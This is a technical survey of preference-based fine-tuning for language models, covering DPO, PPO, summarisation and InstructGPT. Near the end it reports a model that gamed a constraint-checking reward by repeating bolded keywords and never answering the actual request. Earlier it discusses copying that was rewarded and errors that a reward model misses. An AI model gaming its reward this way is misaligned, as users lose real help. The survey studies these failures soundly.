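*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the whole range of outputs, while PPO needs only partial coverage. Song and colleagues address this with HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. This requires generation during training but no new judgments.

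Mismatched data also caused problems on a real task. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions and then trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs compared for helpfulness and safety. PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers much less helpful. The researchers also ran DPO in repeated rounds, training each time on new pairs of answers written by the model and labelled by a reward model. The safety rate reached 99.9%, but PPO's answers were still far more helpful.

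### Fine-tuning on selected samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs only a judge and the ordinary SFT loss. For each prompt, the developer samples several outputs, keeps those that pass or score highest, and fine-tunes on them. With a yes/no oracle, the kept outputs follow q*, the reference distribution with failing outputs removed, so SFT on them moves the policy toward q*. With best-of-16 selection, the policy learns to produce, in a single sample, output of similar quality to the best of 16.

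Fine-tuning only on passing samples discards failures, whereas a policy gradient with a baseline makes them less likely. The model also learns little from hard prompts. With 64 samples per prompt, nearly all prompts with a 10% pass rate yield at least one passing answer, but only 47% of those with a 1% pass rate do. The dataset is therefore skewed toward problems the model could already solve. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning with the improved model helps, because some hard prompts will have become easier.

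Fine-tuning on weakly selected samples improves a model little. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned on only the preferred summary from each comparison, the result was not significantly better than the SFT model. This is unsurprising, since even with a perfect judge, the better of two samples beats a new sample from the same model at most two-thirds of the time. DPO produced a larger improvement from the same pairs because it also used the rejected summaries.

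### Learning from written feedback

A written comment such as "mention that this is his first ever date" identifies what to fix, whereas a comparison conveys at most one bit. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (*Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, 2022) used such comments to create training examples. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT summarised 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote feedback on each summary. The model then produced 20 revisions of each summary, and a program kept the one whose text embedding (a numerical representation of meaning) was most similar to that of the feedback. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

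On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. For a model fine-tuned on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries, the figure was 44%. When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time, also with a standard error of 5 points, so the benefit of the feedback itself was uncertain.

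The same group's larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), used 5,000 pieces of feedback from hired annotators. The win rate over human summaries was only 31.3%, but the comparison was much harder because the annotators had written new reference summaries, which beat the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. Fine-tuning directly on the new summaries gave a win rate of 28.9%. The researchers reached 50.8% only by adding best-of-64 selection with a reward model trained on comparisons.

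With the annotators' feedback, selecting revisions by embedding similarity no longer did better than choosing at random, probably because this feedback was more varied than the researchers' own. Scheurer and colleagues instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback. They justify keeping only the best revision as an approximation to sampling from a target distribution that favours high rewards. Strictly, each revision should be weighted as in distribution matching, and that weight depends on the probability of generating the revision. The researchers could not compute this probability, so they assumed it was equal for all revisions and let the target concentrate on the one with the highest score.

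Much of the improvement came without feedback. When the researchers only told the model to improve its summary, the revision beat the original 59.4% of the time. Feedback raised this to 63.9%, and selecting among five revisions raised it to 69.1%.

### DPO compared with online reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO slightly better than PPO at summarising Reddit posts, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Later comparisons mostly favour online methods. They include *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained both methods on the same preference pairs.

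| Source | Starting model | Test | Offline DPO | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J | Wins over reference summaries, judged by GPT-4 | 61% | PPO, 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Direct comparison on dialogue, judged by GPT-4 (28% ties) | 30% | PPO, 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Code Llama 34B | CodeContests programming problems solved | 0% | PPO, 22.4% |
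| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B | Average over 11 benchmarks, best dataset | 61.0 | PPO, 62.2 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K accuracy | 49.1% | GRPO variant, 58.0% |

PPO's results depend heavily on tuning, which makes early results favouring DPO over PPO hard to interpret. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, Xu and colleagues' first PPO setup lowered Code Llama 34B's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised the score to 44.4%.

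DPO's score of zero on CodeContests needs similar caution because it looks like the result of a failed training run. The SFT model had scored 15.2%, and after DPO it wrote meaningless fragments of code. This shows that DPO can collapse, but it is weak evidence of how the methods usually differ. In Li's experiment, SFT on correct worked solutions scored 54.4%, also above DPO, so sampling does not explain part of DPO's deficit there.

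### The case for on-policy sampling

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, including the loss and the use of a reward model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, instead kept the DPO loss and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the answers. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. For general instructions, a reward model chose the best and worst answers to each prompt. The last two columns show instruction-following scores, with GPT-4o as the judge.

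| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Even the offline pairs came from the model's own answers, sampled before training began, so they were on-policy at the start and became stale as the policy changed. This is strong evidence that refreshing the pairs matters. Constant refreshing was unnecessary in mathematics, where refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9 on Math500. With general instructions, the same interval made training too unstable.

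Online DPO training often diverged suddenly until the researchers changed an optimiser setting. In mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed could make answers collapse to very short ones. The researchers tested only one starting model.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated why fresh samples help. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, with 770-million-parameter policies and an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak win rate, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The result is puzzling because the preference model that labelled the fresh samples was trained only on the comparisons in the offline dataset.

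Wider coverage did not explain the difference. The researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained offline on them. This data covered the same outputs as the online run, but performance hardly improved except on one dataset of chatbot conversations. Light shuffling did little harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that slightly stale samples are good enough.

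Tang and colleagues also generated offline pairs from the strong policies at the end of online training. A policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model, so they concluded that low-quality outputs did not explain the gap between online and offline training either. But the new outputs were both better and further from what the starting policy would write, so the test does not isolate the effect of quality. The most reliable way they found to improve offline training was to use pairs close to the starting policy's own outputs.

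*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that DPO with resampling after each batch has an exponential advantage over any offline learner whose samples all come from the starting policy.

### The case for better data

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. Its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before DPO. Two datasets of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, gave the lowest scores because they made the model much less safe. Scores from the other 12 still spanned 4.8 points. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data raised the score by an average of only 0.7 points across five datasets. Coding improved by 2.9 points and safety by 2.3, but truthfulness fell by 2.5.

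The quality of the judgments mattered more than the quality of the outputs. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers that a language model rated separately on several aspects, such as helpfulness. Choosing the better answer by the average of those ratings gave a score of 61.0, while choosing by a single overall rating gave 60.3. This 0.7-point difference was as large as the average gain from PPO.

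Across the five datasets on which Ivison and colleagues ran both DPO and PPO, average scores spanned 6.3 points with each method. These averages do not show that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO, though *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites the study as part of its evidence for that claim. PPO's reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, so sampling new responses cannot make up for bad judgments in the data.

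Both cases can be right, because the experiments tested different changes. Ivison and colleagues varied the source of the comparisons, while Lanchantin and colleagues kept the same judge and varied the age of the samples. A developer with unreliable comparisons has more to gain from replacing them than from moving to PPO. Once the judge is good and can score new outputs automatically, refreshing the samples is more promising. The best mixture may also change during training, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports for DPO.

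The size of the algorithm's effect also depends on the test. Ivison and colleagues' average includes factual knowledge, which preference training barely changed, whereas PPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 alone was 3.4 points. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K problems with five methods. Their scores differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 on the harder MATH benchmark. Online reinforcement learning ranked first on GSM8K and fourth on MATH.

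## Fine-tuning for summarisation

Summarisation was a good early test of learning from comparisons because people can usually tell which of two summaries is better but struggle to write a rule for deciding. Summaries are also short enough to check, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) notes that bad ones usually fail in recognisable ways, such as getting a fact wrong or missing the main point. The hard part is trading one quality against another. Ziegler and colleagues report that their labellers often had to choose among four summaries that each had some flaw.

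### ROUGE as a measure and as a reward

ROUGE scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Recall is the overlap divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the overlap divided by the length of the new summary. Researchers often report F1, which combines the two.

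Suppose the reference is "The dog bit the postman". The false summary "The postman bit the dog" has a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1 and a ROUGE-2 score of 0.75. The accurate paraphrase "A mail carrier was attacked by a dog" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.15 and a ROUGE-2 score of 0, because it shares only the word "dog" with the reference.

Length also distorts the score, since a longer summary has more chances to match words in the reference. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, measured this on summaries of short conversations. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B wrote 39 words too many on average and had a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.65. After reinforcement learning, it wrote only 3 words too many. Its recall fell to 0.56, but its precision rose from 0.21 to 0.50.

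Researchers used ROUGE as a reward well before they used human comparisons. Solway reports that Paulus and colleagues combined ROUGE with the ordinary next-token objective, and that Wu and Hu added a learned measure of whether neighbouring sentences fit together. Paulus and colleagues concluded in 2017 that optimising a single metric such as ROUGE could make a model worse.

Stiennon and colleagues later compared ROUGE with their reward models by best-of-n sampling from a supervised model, with n up to 2,048. As n grew, human preference for summaries selected using ROUGE peaked earlier and at a much lower level than preference for those selected using a reward model.

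### A model that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on two datasets. One, TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), contains Reddit posts with their writers' own summaries. The other contains CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with the sites' highlights as reference summaries. For each dataset, labellers made about 60,000 judgments, choosing the best of four summaries each time. The researchers collected most of these judgments during training, so labellers kept seeing new outputs from the current policy.

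The main models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT. The table shows how often a majority of three labellers preferred these models' summaries to the alternatives, across 1,024 texts from each dataset.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| SFT model | 97% | 80% |
| SFT followed by reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
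| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A model of this size was unlikely to summarise better than people 96% of the time, and it mostly copied. It took 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries word for word from the post, and 98% of those in its news summaries word for word from the article. It was selective about what it copied. It began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". This selectivity may not have come from the reward, because GPT-2 already skipped such openings before fine-tuning.

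The labelling instructions help explain the copying. The researchers asked for summaries that were useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own. They told labellers to mark down summaries for including information that was not in the text and, for news, quotations that did not appear there verbatim. They did not discourage copying, and a copied sentence is almost certain to meet these criteria. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences before fine-tuning, and because those sentences were accurate, reinforcement learning made copying more common.

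Paraphrasing was risky for models of this size. In a check of 30 summaries per model on each dataset, the copying model produced 26 accurate summaries for Reddit and 29 for news, while the SFT model produced 8 and 19. The SFT model's errors often came from swapping names or wrongly merging sentences. A labeller who cared most about accuracy would have had good reason to prefer the copied summaries.

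That does not fully explain why labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its writer's summary 97% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers only checked for copying, which is much quicker than checking a paraphrase. Collecting judgments during training made quality control harder, and the researchers missed the problem. The reward model may have learned the labellers' choices well, but those choices did not reliably reflect what the researchers wanted.

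### Learning from better comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues changed several things at once. They used larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and began reinforcement learning from an SFT model. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs and stayed in close contact with the labellers. The new instructions put capturing the essence of the post first, followed by clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Labellers wrote what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it.

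The researchers used only Reddit posts, because the opening sentences of a news article make a summary that is hard to beat. From about 3 million posts, they removed duplicates, posts over 512 tokens, posts on some sensitive topics, and posts from forums a general reader would find hard to follow. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169. About two-thirds of these were about relationships. Reinforcement learning does not need reference summaries, so it could use a larger set of 287,790 posts.

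With the final set of 64,832 comparisons, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy produced summaries that labellers preferred to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. An SFT model ten times its size reached 43%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%.

Some of this advantage came from length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries within the 48-token limit. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons:

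log odds that A is preferred = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × ln(length of A / length of B)

Each policy has one fitted quality, and c measures how much labellers favour length. The last term is zero for summaries of equal length. At equal length, labellers would still prefer the larger policy to the references about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's lead over the SFT model of the same size. The correction assumes that extra length has the same effect for every policy, but the larger policy also beat the SFT model in comparisons within narrow ranges of length.

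Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger policy beat the SFT model on all four, with the biggest gain in coverage. It received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the human references.

Copying does not explain these results. In the larger policy's summaries, 46% of word pairs also occurred, in the same order, in the post, compared with 49% for the SFT model of the same size. Simple methods that copied sentences also did poorly with these labellers, although Ziegler's labellers had strongly preferred them on Reddit posts. The filtered dataset also had better reference summaries, so the reversal can't be due entirely to the labelling, but it suggests that the earlier preference for copying reflected how Ziegler's labellers worked.

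The experiment shows a large gain over imitating Reddit users, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them. The researchers could not afford to have labellers spend as many hours writing summaries for SFT as they spent comparing them.

### Transfer to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues then had their Reddit-trained policies summarise news articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries on the same seven-point scale. T5, a Google language model, had been fine-tuned on news summaries.

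| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

The larger policy was rated almost as highly as a model of the same size trained on news, although its summaries were little more than half as long. The researchers suggest that it would have scored higher if it had written more, since its rating rose by 0.87 for every extra 100 characters. But the policy's summaries varied in length by only about 30 characters (one standard deviation), so they give little evidence about much longer ones. Extending the trend to 300 characters gives a rating of about 6.3, higher than every other summary in the table,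 which is too optimistic.

The first three sentences again beat the human references, so the researchers examined 143 articles. In 20, labellers had rated the opening at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because they assumed that the reader had seen the headline. Ten of the 20 contained information missing from the article. The labellers had good reason to mark these references down, and Ziegler's labellers, who saw references from the same dataset, may have had similar reasons. Since labellers preferred the openings overall, a model that perfectly imitated the references would write summaries that readers liked less than the article's opening.

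### An open reproduction

OpenAI did not release everything needed to repeat the experiment. Huang and colleagues rebuilt it with Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each size with four random seeds. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries in place of human labellers. It preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes both beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy. Because the judge was different, the 80% is hard to compare with OpenAI's figures, but quality rose with model size, as in the original work.

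Several of the details that Huang and colleagues list concern the end-of-text token. Programs often use the same token as padding, the filler that makes all the examples in a batch equally long. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the end-of-text token, and the model never learns when to stop. Using a separate token for padding solves this.

The reward model learns to score a summary at its end marker, so a summary that reaches the length limit without one has no meaningful score. During reinforcement learning, the program gives such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which trains the policy to finish within the limit. This works only if finished summaries usually score above −1, which is one reason to shift the reward model's scores so that the reference summaries average zero.

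Huang and colleagues disabled dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They did so because dropout changes a token's probability from one calculation to the next, which would make PPO's ratio differ from 1 before any update.

Dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, an optional detail that was tested directly, produced shorter summaries that won less often. At equal lengths, the versions with and without it did about equally well. Most of the other details were tested only as part of the complete recipe, which worked, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

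Training was unreliable at the smallest model size. Two of the runs moved 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time even though their training rewards were higher. The reward models of that size had agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 77% for the largest.

Solway shows that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can come from ending the summary at the right point. The reward model learned to tell reference summaries from constructed failures, such as shuffled words, endless repetition and copies of the input, and the reward also penalised excess length. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, reinforcement learning raised a length-adjusted ROUGE-1 score from 0.18 for SFT to 0.35, but cutting off the SFT model's output at the first line break raised it to 0.36. The reward was much weaker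 than one learned from human comparisons, but the result is a good reason to try simple clean-up before reinforcement learning.

### Rewards for factual accuracy

A labeller's overall preference mixes accuracy with other qualities. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained on accuracy alone, without human labels. A model wrote two similar summaries of each text, and two automatic metrics scored them. One measured how close each summary was in meaning to the source, and the other measured whether the source implied the summary's claims. The researchers kept only the pairs in which both metrics scored the same summary higher, about 70% of the total, and trained on them with DPO.

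The table gives AlignScore results on Reddit posts. AlignScore is a third automatic measure of factual consistency. The starting models were all SFT models except LLaMA, which had not been fine-tuned specifically for summarisation.

| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning on overall human preferences | DPO on factual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4B | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
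| LLaMA 3.2, 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

The decline in the third column seems to contradict Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers rated the trained policy as more accurate than the SFT model. The two studies used different models, and an automatic score can differ from a careful reader's judgement. The automatic scores here also moved in different directions, with GPT-J's score on another factual measure, FactCC, rising from 30.9 to 34.1. Training on overall preferences can therefore reduce accuracy, but does not always.

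When ChatGPT compared the overall quality of summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred those from the factually trained models to those from models trained on human preferences in only 39% to 43% of cases. It tended to favour more detailed summaries, and the factually trained models left details out, which reduces the risk of getting one wrong.

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to reward both accuracy and good writing. Their reward model marks passages that the source does not support. If it marks nothing, the reward is 1 plus a score for writing quality. Any marked passage removes the writing score, and a summary with a fifth of its text marked gets a reward of −0.2. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a mixture of creative and factual tasks.

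| Reward | Summaries with unsupported content | Creative writing score | Score on other hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Accuracy only | 0.7% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| Writing counts only if nothing is marked | 1.1% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Rewarding writing alone more than tripled the share of summaries with unsupported content. Rewarding accuracy alone made responses shorter and harmed other skills. The last row comes from a schedule that began mainly with creative writing and ended mainly with factual tasks. Reversing that order gave an error rate of 9.6%, higher than with no training.

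The reported error rates probably understate the true ones, because the same reward model was used both to train the policy and to evaluate it. On summaries that people had checked, it detected only 61% of those with unsupported content, so the policy could have learned to make errors that the reward model misses. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

### Rewards for long documents

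Judging summaries of long documents is slow, so recent work mostly uses rewards that a program or model can compute. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), which summarises long documents with images, still uses ROUGE but combines it with three other terms, which measure keyword coverage, agreement with the images, and length. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) rewards summaries that share topics with the source documents and have a suitable length. Both use GRPO.

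Another approach rewards a summary for what a reader could do with it. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to condense the history of an AI agent's work. The training program hides passages of the history and has them reconstructed from the summary. A language model then judges how much of each hidden passage the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The reward is the sum of these two scores, averaged over the hidden passages, minus a penalty for length. Without the penalty, the model would maximise its reward by keeping almost everything.

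Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained a model to keep a running summary as it reads. After each passage, the model rewrites the summary within a fixed token limit, and any fact it drops is lost unless the text repeats it. A single reward for answering questions at the end would not show which of the many rewrites lost the necessary fact. They therefore reward every rewrite, using a second network that sees the correct answers during training:

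reward for usefulness = ln(probability of the answers given the summary / probability of the answers without it)

If the summary raises the probability of the correct answers from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the probability without the summary prevents an empty summary from getting a high reward just because the questions are easy.

This reward alone would encourage the model to invent plausible text that fits the answers. A second reward measures how well the new summary predicts the previous summary and the passage just read, which favours text grounded in the source. In tests on scientific papers and long dialogues, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning, SFT and prompting on both factual grounding and the final task. It needs no human preference labels, but someone must choose the questions or other training targets, and the rewards do little to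 preserve facts that none of those targets require.

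## Fine-tuning for instruction following

Labellers comparing two summaries know what a summary is for, but when users can ask for anything, the standard for a good response depends on the prompt. A translation should stay close to its source, while a story about a bear at the beach can be entirely made up. No automatic measure like ROUGE suits both, and labellers must work out what the user wanted before they can judge a response.

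Ouyang and colleagues had labellers sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Writing tasks such as stories and advertisements made up 46%, open questions 12%, brainstorming 11% and summarisation 4%. About a quarter of the prompts set an explicit constraint, such as a maximum length. Some gave only a few examples of a pattern to continue, with no instruction.

### The InstructGPT experiment

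OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3, a pretrained model. Customers seldom sent instructions to GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first prompts. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on those prompts and let customers try it. Most of the data for the later stages then came from the customers' prompts.

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
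|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT dataset has fewer distinct instructions than prompts, because labellers often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into many prompts by choosing different examples each time. To keep the test fair, they evaluated the models on prompts from customers who were not in the training data.

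The policies had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and all were trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. PPO ran for 256,000 rollouts, about eight per prompt, with β set to 0.02. Labellers prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model had therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used to evaluate the policies.

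Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 often failed because it did not treat the prompt as an instruction, and a good prefix could partly fix that. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best few-shot prefix, a set of examples placed before the user's prompt. Even with the best prefix they found, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time. The contribution of reinforcement learning is clearest in the comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time.

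InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, 21% of its outputs contained invented facts, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The test prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were much the same. They also hired a second group of labellers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The result rules out the possibility that only the people who trained InstructGPT prefer it, but it is weaker evidence about users in general, since both groups came from the same vendors.

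### Why public datasets were a poor substitute

Before InstructGPT, researchers had built large training sets, such as FLAN and T0, by adding instructions to existing public datasets. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. The FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 prompts.

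Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch of tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of what customers wanted, whereas open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The comparison favours models trained on customers' prompts because the test used the same kind of prompt, but that is the right test for a developer who wants to serve those customers.

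### The loss on public benchmarks

In InstructGPT's training, plain PPO made the model worse at several standard language tasks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt includes examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
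| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx, the version that OpenAI named InstructGPT, mixes ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning. With z for a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, it maximises:

E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ E[ln π(z)]

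The first average is the usual penalised reward over the policy's own rollouts. The second is higher when the policy predicts pretraining text better. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pieces of pretraining text for every rollout. Adding the second average recovered most of the lost performance and had little effect on labellers' preferences.

A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, since it also holds the policy near its starting point. The researchers tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference model and the KL coefficient β as high as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. The reward dropped sharply, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover.

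This is probably because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's answers to customers' prompts. If those prompts rarely ask for a translation from French, an update that damages translation incurs almost no penalty, however large β is. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text, so it counteracts such damage directly.

The PPO-ptx model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. SFT alone lowered the score by almost as much, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the decline.

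### What InstructGPT still got wrong

When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories instead of rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises. InstructGPT also hedged on easy questions, such as when it gave the answer that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The researchers suspect the hedging came from their instructions to labellers to reward humility.

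The model also did poorly on prompts with several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and on constraints that require counting, such as a summary with a fixed number of sentences. A program can check the number of sentences, and researchers have since based rewards on such checks.

### Rewards for checkable constraints

The standard test of instruction following is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum length or a required keyword, each checked by a short program. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 types. They wrote 58 new types for a test called IFBench, including a requirement that the response contain two statements for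 every question it asks. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

The training data combined the 25 constraint types from IFEval with 29 new ones, called IFTrain. Attaching up to five or six constraints to each prompt from a public SFT dataset produced about 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts. The reward added up the constraints that an answer satisfied, and GRPO updated the policy. Training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through DPO raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on IFBench, whose constraint types were all absent from training, rose from 25.5 to 44.6.

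The gain therefore carried over to unseen constraints, and variety in the training data helped. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though, according to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), most IFBench prompts contain only one. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the exact test range.

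Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and checks. GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7, but their IFBench scores were 30.6 and 29.3. The preference pairs for DPO came from five other models, which probably lowered its scores. Even so, the large advantage of online training was mostly on constraints the policy had been trained on.

Later developers have automated the writing of constraints. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for a general-purpose open model, has one stage of reinforcement learning for instruction following. For this stage, a larger model wrote 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each, and a Python check for every constraint.

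### Answers that satisfy the check and ignore the request

The Tülu model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 during the same training. One training prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never discussed the flower shop. The reward checked only the form of the answer, so discussing the shop would not have increased it.

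Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model trained on human preferences. For answers that satisfied some constraints, the program added 1 to the reward if the reward model scored the answer above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the score on IFBench, which tests unseen constraints, fell to 30. That was only 4.5 points above the starting model, so most of the earlier gain was lost.

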